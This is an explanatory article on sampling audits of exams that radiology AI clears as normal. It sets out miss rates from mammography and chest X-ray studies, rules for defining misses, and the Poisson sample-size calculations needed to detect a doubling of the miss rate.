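# How many AI-cleared normal exams must radiologists re-read? Random and score-enriched sampling audits

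## What is an AI-cleared exam, and why re-read a sample of them?

An AI-cleared exam is one that an AI has reported as normal and no radiologist has read. Many of the X-rays, mammograms and scans that radiologists read are reported as normal. Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for screening programmes, estimates that around 97% of mammograms in breast screening are normal, but in Europe two radiologists usually read each one, according to MedTech Dive. In primary care, up to 80% of a day's chest X-rays may show no abnormality, according to *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, an explainer from Oxipit, a Lithuanian company whose software can report such X-rays on its own.

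Some cleared exams show disease. A cleared exam is a miss if it has a finding that the report should have mentioned. A hospital that starts using such software accepts that a few misses will occur, but it needs a way to notice if they become more common. The direct way is for a radiologist to re-read some of the cleared exams. It is hard to decide how many to re-read, and which ones, because misses are so rare.

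### From image to AI score

The software is a neural network, a program that passes an image's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic to produce a number called the AI score. Developers train it on exams for which they already know the answer, adjusting the arithmetic until abnormal exams tend to score high and normal exams low, so a higher score means a more suspicious exam. Some products look for many findings at once. Oxipit's ChestLink, for example, checks chest X-rays for 75 abnormalities, according to DeepLearning.AI's *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. Such products need a rule for combining many answers into one verdict, such as taking the highest score.

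An AI score ranks exams, but it isn't a probability unless someone has calibrated it. An exam that scores 0.04 is not necessarily twice as likely to hide a tumour as one that scores 0.02.

Using the score requires someone to choose a clearance threshold. Exams that score below it are reported as normal, and the rest go to a radiologist. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) studied an algorithm at two NHS trusts, in Somerset and in Calderdale and Huddersfield. It gives an abnormality score to every chest X-ray a GP requests and labels the lowest-scoring ones "High Confidence Normal". The trusts use this label as decision support, whereas an autonomous product issues it as the report.

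A higher threshold clears more exams but also clears more abnormal ones by mistake, so choosing a threshold means judging how many misses to accept. Louis Lind Plesner, who led a Danish study of 1,961 patients, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that before the study "we didn't know what the appropriate threshold was". According to a case study from Oxipit, Leiden University Medical Centre, which uses ChestLink, is modelling how many more X-rays it could label normal if it accepted slightly lower sensitivity.

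The AI misses abnormalities because the scores of normal and abnormal exams overlap. A faint nodule behind the heart may change the pixels so little that the exam scores like a healthy one, and an abnormality that was rare in the training data may barely raise the score. The AI can therefore clear an abnormal exam that scores low. Oxipit's explainer says that ChestLink leaves an exam to the radiologist at the slightest suspicion, but suspicion here means a high score, which these exams lack.

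The number of misses also depends on how serious a finding must be to count, so a department has to choose its definition before it starts counting. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a Danish study of 1,529 patients, tested ChestLink (as AuntMinnie reported) against the readings of thoracic radiologists. The software labelled 10 of the 1,100 abnormal radiographs as normal, but only 1 of the 617 with critical abnormalities.

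### Sensitivity, prevalence and the miss rate

Companies usually quote sensitivity, which is how often the AI passes an exam to a radiologist when the exam shows a finding. An auditor of cleared exams measures the miss rate, which is the number of misses per 1,000 cleared exams. Statisticians call this proportion the false omission rate. How sensitivity relates to the miss rate depends on prevalence, the share of all exams that show a finding.

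The invented figures below follow 10,000 exams, about five months' work for a site that takes 2,000 a month and clears 1,200 of them.

| | At the start | Sensitivity falls | Prevalence rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams with a finding | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| – sent to a radiologist | 297 | 294 | 594 |
| – cleared (misses) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Normal exams cleared | 5,997 | 5,997 | 5,812 |
| All cleared exams | 6,000 | 6,003 | 5,818 |
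| Sensitivity | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Prevalence | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| **Misses per 1,000 cleared exams** | **0.50** | **1.00** | **1.03** |

Write *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for the share of normal exams that the AI clears (about 62% here). Then

miss rate = 1,000 × *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*].

When misses are rare, the first term in the bracket hardly matters, so the miss rate is almost proportional to 1 − *s*, the share of findings the algorithm misses. A fall in sensitivity from 99% to 98% doubles the misses. Prevalence has nearly as direct an effect. If twice as many patients arrive with something to find, the same algorithm will miss twice as many of them.

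This is also why a hospital can learn little about its own cleared exams from a sensitivity figure. In the Danish study, 72% of the radiographs were abnormal, so even at a sensitivity of 99.1%, ten of the about 130 exams that the software would have cleared were abnormal.

The two kinds of doubling harm the same number of patients, but radiologists would notice only the one caused by higher prevalence. When prevalence doubles, the number of findings in the exams that still reach them rises from 297 to 594. When sensitivity falls, that number drops from 297 to 294, which they could not detect because chance alone moves a count of that size by about 17 in either direction.

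### What is in use

Oxipit (2022) announced ChestLink's CE mark, the sign that a product meets European Union law, on 29 March 2022. The certificate puts ChestLink in Class IIb, for medium- to high-risk devices. The Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

Oxipit describes a site reaching autonomous reporting in three steps. First, ChestLink runs over a couple of years of the site's old X-rays to estimate how many it could clear and to find possible misses. Then it runs in the background while radiologists still read every exam, and both teams study each exam that the software marked as normal and the radiologist did not. It reports alone only after these two steps. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* adds that an analytics page lists which cases the software reported, and gives a claimed sensitivity of 99% with "zero clinically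 relevant errors" in the pilot sites. The company promises that periodic audits will continue in the autonomous stage, but doesn't say how many exams a radiologist should re-read.

Despite ChestLink's certificate, it is unclear how many exams it clears without anyone looking at the images. At Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania, it reports about 80% of occupational-health chest X-rays, and the examining doctor can act on the result at once. But payment rules there require a radiologist to sign off every report, according to Oxipit. A radiologist can sign a report without looking at the image, and an audit should count those exams as AI-cleared. Leiden has held back from fully autonomous reporting for legal reasons.

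Breast screening followed when Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that it had received a Class IIb certificate for "autonomous triage" in organised screening. The AI may report the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. An earlier certificate covered the software as an independent second reader (AuntMinnieEurope, *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*). Programmes can adopt the new mode now, subject to national guidelines, though Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, does not expect them to do so immediately.

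Vara credits the certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). The company says ATMON sets and monitors each site's operating point (in effect, its threshold) and tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health and "daily performance signals". Muff's post also lists the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, which is the share of women called back for more tests. If any of these moves outside defined limits, the site goes back to full reading by radiologists.

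Monitoring these should quickly reveal a new mammography machine that shifts the scores. But the cancer detection rate, like the count that fell from 297 to 294 in the example, would hardly change after a modest loss of sensitivity among cleared exams. Neither Vara's release nor Muff's post mentions a radiologist re-reading cleared exams, and neither does the coverage in AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* or The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Vara may well do this, or may have shown the certifying body a plan for it, but it has not said so publicly.

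The published evidence does not fill the gap. Vara points to PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Radiologists working with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the comparison group. The Next Web pointed out that PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, and that the radiologists chose for themselves when to use the AI. PRAIM is therefore good evidence that the software helps people who read mammograms, but much weaker evidence about mammograms that nobody reads.

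### What the rules and the guidance ask for

Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Under a 2026 amendment to the Act, this requirement does not apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

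Even the 2028 date may not apply to radiology. For now, the Act's requirements apply directly to medical devices, as Team-NB, the association of the bodies that certify them, has confirmed. But a separate proposal to revise device law would lift the high-risk requirements from medical devices, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament is due to vote on that revision in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Either way, the Act's oversight article requires systems that people can effectively supervise and sets no number of exams to check.

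In March 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists published *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting*, which told British departments to audit AI outputs regularly against a reference standard, ideally pathology results or the patient's final outcome, though the radiologist's report will do. Departments should also track how often AI and humans disagree, watch for changes in the patients they see, and take particular care after any update to the AI or the scanners.

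At one site, a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the AI's recall rate to nearly half of all exams. Staff noticed because the error gave them more work. If an upgrade instead lowered scores, more abnormal exams would fall below the clearance threshold, and the first sign might be a lighter workload.

None of the guidance's four appendices gives a sample size. The first lists questions for suppliers, the second describes a child's brain scan that an AI triage tool failed to prioritise, and the fourth covers software updates. The third comes closest with a model audit for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), but it leaves audit frequency, sample size and the level that triggers action to be "locally defined" in proportion to risk and workload. Its one example is that a rise in the disagreement rate from 3% to 8% over two audits might prompt a closer look.

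The model audit also shows how much the usual methods depend on a human reader. Its simple version reviews only the X-rays the AI flagged, so it cannot find misses. Its fuller version searches radiologists' reports for pneumothorax and counts a miss when a report mentions one but the AI output does not. This works well while a radiologist reports every X-ray, as in Oxipit's background stage.

Once the AI clears exams autonomously, a cleared exam has no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. The department can still compute a disagreement rate from the exams its radiologists read, but those disagreements are mostly false alarms, and the rate leaves out abnormal exams that the AI cleared by mistake. A few of these misses will be discovered when patients come back ill, often long afterwards and sometimes at another hospital.

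An audit therefore has to create the comparison by asking radiologists to read exams the AI has cleared. Re-reading all of them would undo the reduction in workload that the hospital bought the AI to achieve, so the department re-reads a sample. It can draw the sample at random or take more of the exams that scored just under the threshold. Laboratories faced the same choice in the 1990s, when machines began to clear cervical smears. Either method has few misses to find, because at the miss rates in the table, a month's 1,200 cleared exams contain on average 0.6 misses before the doubling and 1.2 after it.

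## How many misses are there to find among cleared exams?

At 0.5 misses per 1,000 cleared exams, a site that clears 1,200 exams a month has about seven misses a year. That rate is plausible for breast screening but usually too low for chest X-rays. Even at cautious thresholds, researchers have counted from about 1 to almost 200 misses per 1,000 cleared chest X-rays, depending on who the patients were and which findings they included. A department has to estimate its own baseline miss rate first, because the number of exams to re-read depends on it.

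In the studies below, radiologists also read the exams, because counting the misses required it. "Cleared" therefore means that the AI would have cleared the exam if it had worked alone.

### Mammograms

The most direct recent evidence comes from AITIC, a trial in the screening programme of Córdoba, Spain. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published its results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The trial included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Every exam went through both standard reading by two radiologists and a second procedure, in which an AI called Transpara cleared the exams it classed as low risk and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. This paired design shows what standard reading found in the exams that the AI cleared.

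The AI cleared 63.6% of the exams, or about 19,900. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. If all 11 were in cleared exams, the miss rate was 0.55 per 1,000 cleared exams. It may have been lower, because some of the 11 may have been in exams that the AI passed on to two radiologists who both dismissed them.

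The company's figures are not quite consistent, though. Its detection rates of 6.3 per 1,000 women for standard reading and 7.3 for the AI strategy imply about 31 extra cancers, but 54 minus 11 is 43. If the rates and the 54 are right, the AI strategy missed about 23 cancers rather than 11, and the ceiling would be nearer 1.2 per 1,000. For 10 of the 11 cancers, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer, so a single radiologist re-reading those exams could easily miss them again.

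In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) found a lower rate in an earlier year of the same programme, with the same version of the AI. There was 1 cancer among 7,917 low-risk exams, or 0.13 per 1,000. With only twelve cancers in the two groups together, chance could explain the gap between 0.13 and 0.55. The lower figure may also be too low because the radiologists saw the AI's output while they read, and a low-risk label may have made them less inclined to recall a woman.

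Neither figure includes cancers that no reader saw. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, counted many of these using the Norwegian cancer registry, which records interval cancers, those diagnosed in the two years after a screening that found nothing. They ran Vara's software on old mammograms and set the threshold so that it cleared 70% of them, about 712,000 exams. Radiologists had found 107 cancers in those exams at screening, or 0.15 per 1,000. Adding the 625 interval cancers that followed those exams raises the rate to 1.03 per 1,000, almost seven times as high.

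Not all of the 625 were misses, because some tumours probably either had not begun to grow or left no trace on the image. The miss rate for this software at this threshold therefore lies between 0.15 and 1.03. The exact rate matters to patients because the invasive interval cancers were more dangerous on average than the invasive cancers found at screening. Of the invasive interval cancers in cleared exams, 39% were of the highest grade, compared with 17% of the invasive cancers found at screening.

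If the AI cleared 90% of the exams instead of 50%, the rate for screen-detected cancers would rise about elevenfold, from 0.04 to 0.46 per 1,000. With interval cancers included, the rate would little more than double, from 0.71 to 1.68. A programme that sets its threshold by looking only at cancers its radiologists found will therefore see the rate rise steeply as it clears more exams, but will overlook most of the cancers already below the threshold.

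Older software did worse on the narrower count. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, about half of the exams had low-risk scores, and these exams included 7 screen-detected cancers, or 1.4 per 1,000. A panel of radiologists judged six of the seven to be clearly visible. The AI can evidently clear cancers that are plain to a person, but seven cases are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

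### Chest X-rays

Two large studies of chest X-rays give the same rate of clinically significant errors, 0.05%, but the rate describes rather different results in each. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran an AI for a year at five NHS hospital sites without letting it affect patients' care. Among 63,083 X-rays, experts confirmed 31 clinically significant misses. Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* describes a Moscow study of 575,549 preventive chest exams, mostly of people with no known illness.

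Both percentages are shares of all exams, while an audit draws only on the cleared ones. The AI cleared 20% of the British X-rays and 54.8% of the Moscow exams. Per 1,000 cleared exams, the British study had 2.5 significant misses and the Moscow study 0.9. Anyone who takes a baseline from a paper has to check whether the denominator is all exams or only cleared ones. Mansoor, Schmuecking and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI to Identify Chest Radiographs with No Actionable Disease*, report a miss rate of 0.3% for a Siemens system in 14,057 American outpatients. The system cleared only 2,938 of those X-rays, and 47 of the cleared X-rays showed actionable disease, or 16 per 1,000.

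The largest count for Oxipit's ChestLink comes from a conference presentation. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports that researchers in Birmingham compared the software with clinicians' reports. ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays. The clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 cases that the software called normal, and the researchers judged 15 of these clinically significant, or about 1.5 per 1,000 cleared X-rays.

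Miss rates are much higher in studies of hospital patients where specialists labelled each X-ray. The Danish study of ChestLink, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, found ten misses, or 77 per 1,000 cleared exams, and one of the ten was critical.

A second Danish study, of 1,961 patients, tried several thresholds on another AI. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) gives the numbers of "remarkable" and "unremarkable" X-rays, and AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the share of each that the AI would have cleared. Together they imply the following:

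- At 99.9% sensitivity, the AI clears about 180 exams, of which 1 is remarkable (6 per 1,000).
- At 99% sensitivity, it clears about 356, of which 12 are remarkable (34 per 1,000).
- At 98% sensitivity, it clears about 410, of which 25 are remarkable (61 per 1,000).

The last step clears only 54 more exams, and 13 of those are remarkable. The one miss at the strictest setting was an acute rib fracture, graded as critical and faintly visible in the image RSNA published. The AI missed it at every threshold, and the radiologist had also missed it in the original report.

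*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest breakdown by severity. Three chest radiologists sorted 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals into five levels, from normal to critical. At a conservative threshold, the AI cleared 314 of them, of which 60 were not normal: 45 had clinically irrelevant findings, 11 had relevant ones, 4 had urgent ones and none had critical ones. At the manufacturer's default threshold, which the company chose for detecting disease, not for clearing exams, the AI cleared 753, of which 311 were not normal.

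The table gives misses per 1,000 cleared exams. Each column includes the more serious findings to its left, and a dash means there is no usable count for that level. Cancers on mammograms are in the middle column.

| Study | Cleared exams | Critical or urgent | Significant or worse | Any finding counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms** | | | | |
| Elías-Cabot and colleagues, Córdoba 2021–22 | 7,917 | – | 0.13 | – |
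| Hovda and colleagues, seen at screening | 712,000 | – | 0.15 | – |
| ScreenPoint Medical, AITIC | 19,900 | – | up to 0.55 | – |
| Hovda and colleagues, with interval cancers | 712,000 | – | 1.03 | – |
| **Chest X-rays** | | | | |
| Vasilev, Moscow preventive exams | 315,400 | – | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| AuntMinnie, Birmingham | 9,821 | – | 1.5 | 43 |
| Storey and colleagues, five NHS sites | 12,422 | – | 2.5 | about 60 |
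| Mansoor and colleagues, US outpatients | 2,938 | 0 | 3.1 | 16 |
| RSNA, Danish hospitals, strictest threshold | 180 | 6 | – | 6 |
| RSNA, Danish hospitals, loosest threshold | 410 | at least 7 | – | 61 |
| *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* | 130 | 8 | – | 77 |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, conservative threshold | 314 | 13 | 48 | 191 |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, default threshold | 753 | 37 | 145 | 413 |

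### Which findings should count as misses?

In the Dutch study, the miss rate ranges from 0 to 191 per 1,000 cleared exams, depending on which findings count as misses, with the same patients, software and threshold. At these rates, a site that clears 1,200 exams a month would have about 230 misses a month if it counted every finding, 57 if it left out clinically irrelevant ones, and 15 if it counted only urgent ones. Most of the difference comes from findings such as pacemakers and calcified aortas, which no one would want an alarm for.

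Research teams also differ on which findings count as clinically significant. *Анализ ошибок автоматической сортировки профилактических исследований грудной клетки* (Бажин, Васильев and Владзимирский, 2025) reviews the errors of the Moscow study and lists 290 clinically significant misses and 121 insignificant ones. Of the 121, 76 were healed fractures and one was an enlarged heart. Schalekamp and colleagues classed both findings as clinically relevant, and Mansoor and colleagues counted scoliosis as actionable. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article on whether such reporting is feasible, names the definition of "normal" as a key issue.

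The second Danish study classified findings by what the radiologist would do about them instead of using such lists. A finding was insignificant if it belonged in the report but called for no action, and significant if the radiologist would expect someone to act on it. It was critical if the radiologist would phone the referring doctor at once, check that the doctor already knew, or state in the report that the patient needed follow-up imaging. This kind of definition is probably better for an audit because it also covers findings that nobody thought to list, but two radiologists may classify the same finding differently.

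An audit that counts every missed finding needs far fewer re-reads because there are more misses to find. But radiologists are inconsistent about recording minor findings. In the first Danish study, the routine reports mentioned 93.5% of the critical abnormalities but only 72.3% of all abnormalities. A count of minor misses would therefore reflect the re-reader's habits as well as the AI's performance. Critical findings are too rare to track. Mansoor and colleagues found none in 2,938 cleared exams, so a department couldn't tell if the rate of critical misses had doubled. For chest X-rays, findings that call for action are the best compromise because they matter to patients and, in the larger studies, appear in roughly 1 to 3 of every 1,000 cleared exams.

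Even with a careful definition, radiologists can disagree about single cases. The three Dutch radiologists all agreed on the urgency of only one of the four "urgent" misses, a mass at the root of the left lung that a CT scan confirmed. Two of them also rated a small nodule as urgent, but earlier and later CT scans showed that it was a lymph node. If only the mass counts, the rate drops from 13 to 3 per 1,000. A department therefore has to decide in advance whether to count misses before or after adjudication, and use the same rule for the baseline and every later audit.

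### Why a trial's miss rate may not be the hospital's own

The first problem is that the studies found too few misses to estimate the rate precisely. The 11 cancers in AITIC give a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.99 per 1,000 for the true rate. The upper end is more than three times the lower, but the audit is supposed to detect a change of only a doubling. The single critical miss among 130 Danish X-rays is compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 42 per 1,000. A count of zero doesn't mean much by itself either. If critical misses occurred once in every 1,000 cleared exams, a study of 2,938 such exams would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

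The number of misses also depends on how many patients have abnormal X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) tabulates errors from 11 studies, including one at visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates and one at a general hospital in Singapore. The AI in Singapore was slightly more sensitive (97.6% against 96.2%), but it had about 50 misses per 1,000 cleared exams, compared with 0.8 in the Emirates. This is because 61% of the Singapore X-rays were abnormal, compared with only 1.5% of those from the visa centres. These figures are approximate, because the reviewers reconstructed many of the counts from published percentages, and their row for the Dutch study does not match that paper. However, such inaccuracies are unlikely to account for a sixtyfold gap.

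A poor AI can still have a low miss rate among cleared exams if the disease is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites an emergency department where 99.7% of the X-rays that an AI called free of pneumothorax were correctly classified. Only 4 of the 346 patients had a pneumothorax, and the AI missed one of them. A trauma centre that used this figure as its baseline would soon see an apparent rise in its miss rate, because pneumothorax is more common there.

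Equipment has a smaller effect. In Norway, the software gave a mammogram with cancer a higher score than one without cancer 92.7% of the time on Siemens machines and 89.5% of the time on GE machines. The women also differed between centres, so the machines may not explain the whole gap.

Radiologists in Aberdeen took a second look at 1,345 mammograms that an AI had flagged but two readers had not recalled, and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 from routine screening (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). That second look covered only exams the AI thought suspicious. A cancer that the AI and both readers overlook comes to light only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, and the study's three-year follow-up is not yet complete. Some of these are interval cancers,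 which are diagnosed between screenings. In the Swedish MASAI trial, interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*.

This can mislead an audit. Suppose a hospital takes its baseline from old radiology reports, which mention 72% of abnormalities, as in Denmark, and a careful specialist then re-reads cleared exams and finds every abnormality. The miss rate will seem to rise by nearly 40%, although the AI has not changed. Software that reads the reports can distort the baseline in the other direction. Storey and colleagues had to discard 412 discrepancies because the program that sorted the reports had mislabelled them. The baseline and the audit need to use the same kind of reading, by people with the same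 training and the same access to the patient's earlier images.

A hospital's own exams are therefore a better source for the baseline than any trial, but collecting enough of them takes a long time. At 1,200 cleared exams a month, two years of old X-rays, about what Oxipit starts with, include 28,800 cleared exams. At 0.5 misses per 1,000, about 14 of these would be misses. With 14 misses, the true rate could still be anywhere between 0.27 and 0.82 per 1,000.

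## How many exams must be re-read if they are drawn at random?

The simplest audit uses a random sample. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that British hospitals have radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal, but it doesn't specify how many. To detect a doubling from 0.5 misses per 1,000 cleared exams, radiologists would need to re-read about 18,100. A site that clears 1,200 exams a month would have to re-read every one of them for about fifteen months.

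A random sample is easy to interpret because the share of misses in it directly estimates the miss rate, whatever scores the AI gave. However, almost every exam in it is normal. The calculations below assume, optimistically, that the re-reader finds every miss. They also assume that the department tests its count of misses only once, when the sample is complete.

### What a sample without misses shows

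Suppose a radiologist re-reads *n* cleared exams and finds no misses. If each exam has a probability *p* of being a miss, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is 3.0. The upper 95% limit for the miss rate is therefore about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it works for samples of more than 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and were inclined to report its risk as zero.

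If radiologists re-read 3,000 exams and find no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1 per 1,000, and the department can conclude that the rate has not doubled from 0.5 per 1,000. However, most audits of this size will find at least one miss even when the AI is performing exactly as it did at the start. At 0.5 misses per 1,000, a sample of 3,000 exams contains 1.5 misses on average and has only a 22% chance of containing none. With 6,000 exams, that chance falls to 5%.

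At the baseline rate, the most likely result of re-reading 3,000 exams is one miss. One miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 per 1,000, so the department can't rule out even a tripling of the baseline rate.

The rule also gives an upper limit, which people sometimes mistake for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds their pessimism. If ten hospitals each re-read 300 exams and find nothing, each has an upper limit of 10 per 1,000. Averaging the ten limits still gives 10 per 1,000, while pooling the 3,000 exams gives a limit of 1 per 1,000.

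*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the sample with what is already known. Suppose a hospital had found 14 misses in 28,800 cleared exams before the AI went into use. If 3,000 re-reads then turn up no misses, a simple Bayesian calculation combines the two sets and lowers the estimate from 0.49 to 0.44 per 1,000, which is more sensible than a warning that the rate might be 1 per 1,000. But an audit is meant to detect whether the AI has changed, and the old data keep the estimate close to the old rate. If the 3,000 re-reads had turned up three misses, twice the old rate, the combined estimate would be only 0.53 per 1,000.

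### Counting misses and setting an alarm

A better audit allows for some misses and tests whether there are too many. When many exams each have a small, independent chance of being a miss, the number of misses in a sample follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the chance of finding exactly *k* is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!.

A sample of 18,100 re-reads contains 9.05 misses on average at the baseline rate, and 18.1 if that rate doubles. The department sets the alarm at the smallest count for which the chance of seeing that many misses or more is at most 5% when the AI is unchanged. With 9.05 misses expected, the chance of 14 or more is 7.6% and the chance of 15 or more is 4.3%, so the department sets the alarm at 15. The power is the chance of reaching 15 misses when 18.1 are expected, which is 80%.

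The same steps give the results for other sample sizes:

| Re-reads | Misses expected at baseline | Misses expected after a doubling | Alarm at | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 1.9% | 18% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3.4% | 39% |
| 12,000 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 4.3% | 65% |
| 18,100 | 9.05 | 18.1 | 15 | 4.3% | 80% |
| 24,800 | 12.4 | 24.8 | 19 | 4.9% | 90% |

With 3,000 re-reads, the audit would fail to detect a doubling of the miss rate about four times in five. Three or four misses in that sample would give a department some reason to worry, but it could not raise an alarm without exceeding its own 5% limit on false alarms.

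The false alarm rates are uneven because a count has to be a whole number. As a result, rounding up the number of re-reads can lower the power. With 18,500 re-reads, 400 more than before rounding, an alarm at 15 has a false alarm rate of 5.01%. Keeping the rate to at most 5% means moving the alarm to 16, which reduces the power to 75%. It is more sensible to leave the alarm at 15.

The assumption that misses are independent matters more. If a patient with an overlooked nodule has two X-rays in the sample, one failure of the AI counts as two misses. In the extreme case where misses always come in pairs, an alarm set at 15 misses would have a false alarm rate of about 9%. A department can prevent most of this by counting each patient once. That doesn't help when a faulty X-ray detector spoils a week's images, but the department would want to know about that failure.

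### How the rise and the baseline change the number

For a given relative rise, what the audit needs is a fixed number of expected misses. A doubling takes about 9 at the baseline rate, a tripling about 3 and a 50% rise about 30. Dividing by the baseline rate gives the number of re-reads. All the figures in this table are for 80% power:

| Misses per 1,000 at baseline | 50% rise (alarm at 40) | Doubling (alarm at 15) | Tripling (alarm at 7) |
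|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60,300 | 18,100 | 6,050 |
| 1 | 30,100 | 9,060 | 3,030 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 3,020 | 1,010 |
| 15 | 2,010 | 600 | 200 |

The lower rows are realistic for chest X-rays. At a rate of 3 per 1,000, the example site could detect a doubling of that rate by re-reading a fifth of a year's cleared exams. At 15 per 1,000, it would need to re-read only half a month's cleared exams.

Trial designers also often base sample size on the number of events. De Vries and colleagues set theirs at 65 confirmed cancers rather than a number of women, and estimated how long the study would have to run to reach that target. The study ended with 106 confirmed cancers.

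Most textbooks give a formula that avoids the trial and error of finding an alarm count. It treats the count as normally distributed. With *p*₀ for the baseline rate and *p*₁ for the raised one, both as proportions,

*n* = (1.645√*p*₀ + 0.842√*p*₁)² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The 1.645 stands for the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.842 for 80% power. For a rise from 0.0005 to 0.001, the formula gives about 16,100 re-reads, which is 2,000 too few. A Poisson count with a small mean has a longer upper tail than the bell curve, so large counts happen by chance more often than the formula predicts. With 16,100 re-reads, setting the alarm at 13 misses gives a false alarm rate of 6.6%. Setting it at 14 lowers the rate to 3.6% but reduces the power to 73%.

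*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule of thumb that the normal approximation is safe with at least five expected events. Here there are eight, and the approximation still underestimates the number of exams needed. It is fine for a first guess, and its error shrinks at higher counts. For a 50% rise, it gives 57,300 exams instead of 60,300.

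The smaller samples in the lower rows of the table can reliably detect only larger absolute increases in misses. A doubling from 3 per 1,000 adds 3 misses per 1,000 cleared exams, while a doubling from 0.5 adds half a miss. To detect a rise of half a miss, from 3 to 3.5 per 1,000, the department with the higher baseline would need about 78,000 re-reads. Counting more kinds of finding raises the baseline, so it can hide a small absolute rise in missed dangerous findings.

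Demanding more certainty takes far fewer re-reads than trying to detect a smaller rise, such as 50%. Going from 80% to 90% power increases the number of re-reads from 18,100 to 24,800, or about 37%, with the alarm set at 19. Keeping 80% power but cutting the false alarm rate to 1% takes about 28,000 re-reads.

### When the baseline is itself an estimate

The calculations so far assume that the true miss rate is known to be 0.5 per 1,000. But the hospital's 14 misses in 28,800 old exams show only that its true rate is probably between 0.27 and 0.82 per 1,000.

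Suppose it sets the alarm at 15 misses anyway. If the true rate was 0.82 per 1,000 all along, 18,100 re-reads will contain about 15 misses, and the chance of a false alarm is 52%. If the true rate was 0.27 per 1,000 and has doubled to 0.54, the sample will contain about 10 misses, and the chance that the alarm goes off is 7%.

One remedy is to compare the number of misses in *m* baseline exams with the number in *n* audit re-reads. If the miss rate has not changed, each miss has an *n*/(*n* + *m*) chance of being in the audit sample. The department can therefore use a binomial test to check whether the audit contains more of the misses than expected, without assuming a baseline rate.

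For the sample size there is a handy approximation. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about one quarter, whatever its mean, so the test has 80% power when

(√*p*₁ − √*p*₀)² = (1.645 + 0.842)²/4 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*).

For a doubling from 0.5 per 1,000 this comes down to 1/*n* + 1/*m* = 1/18,000. An exact test needs somewhat more exams than these:

| Cleared exams in the baseline | Re-reads needed to detect a doubling |
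|---|---|
| Rate known exactly | 18,000 |
| 200,000 | 19,800 |
| 100,000 | 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 28,100 |
| 28,800 | 48,000 |
| 18,000 or fewer | no number is enough |

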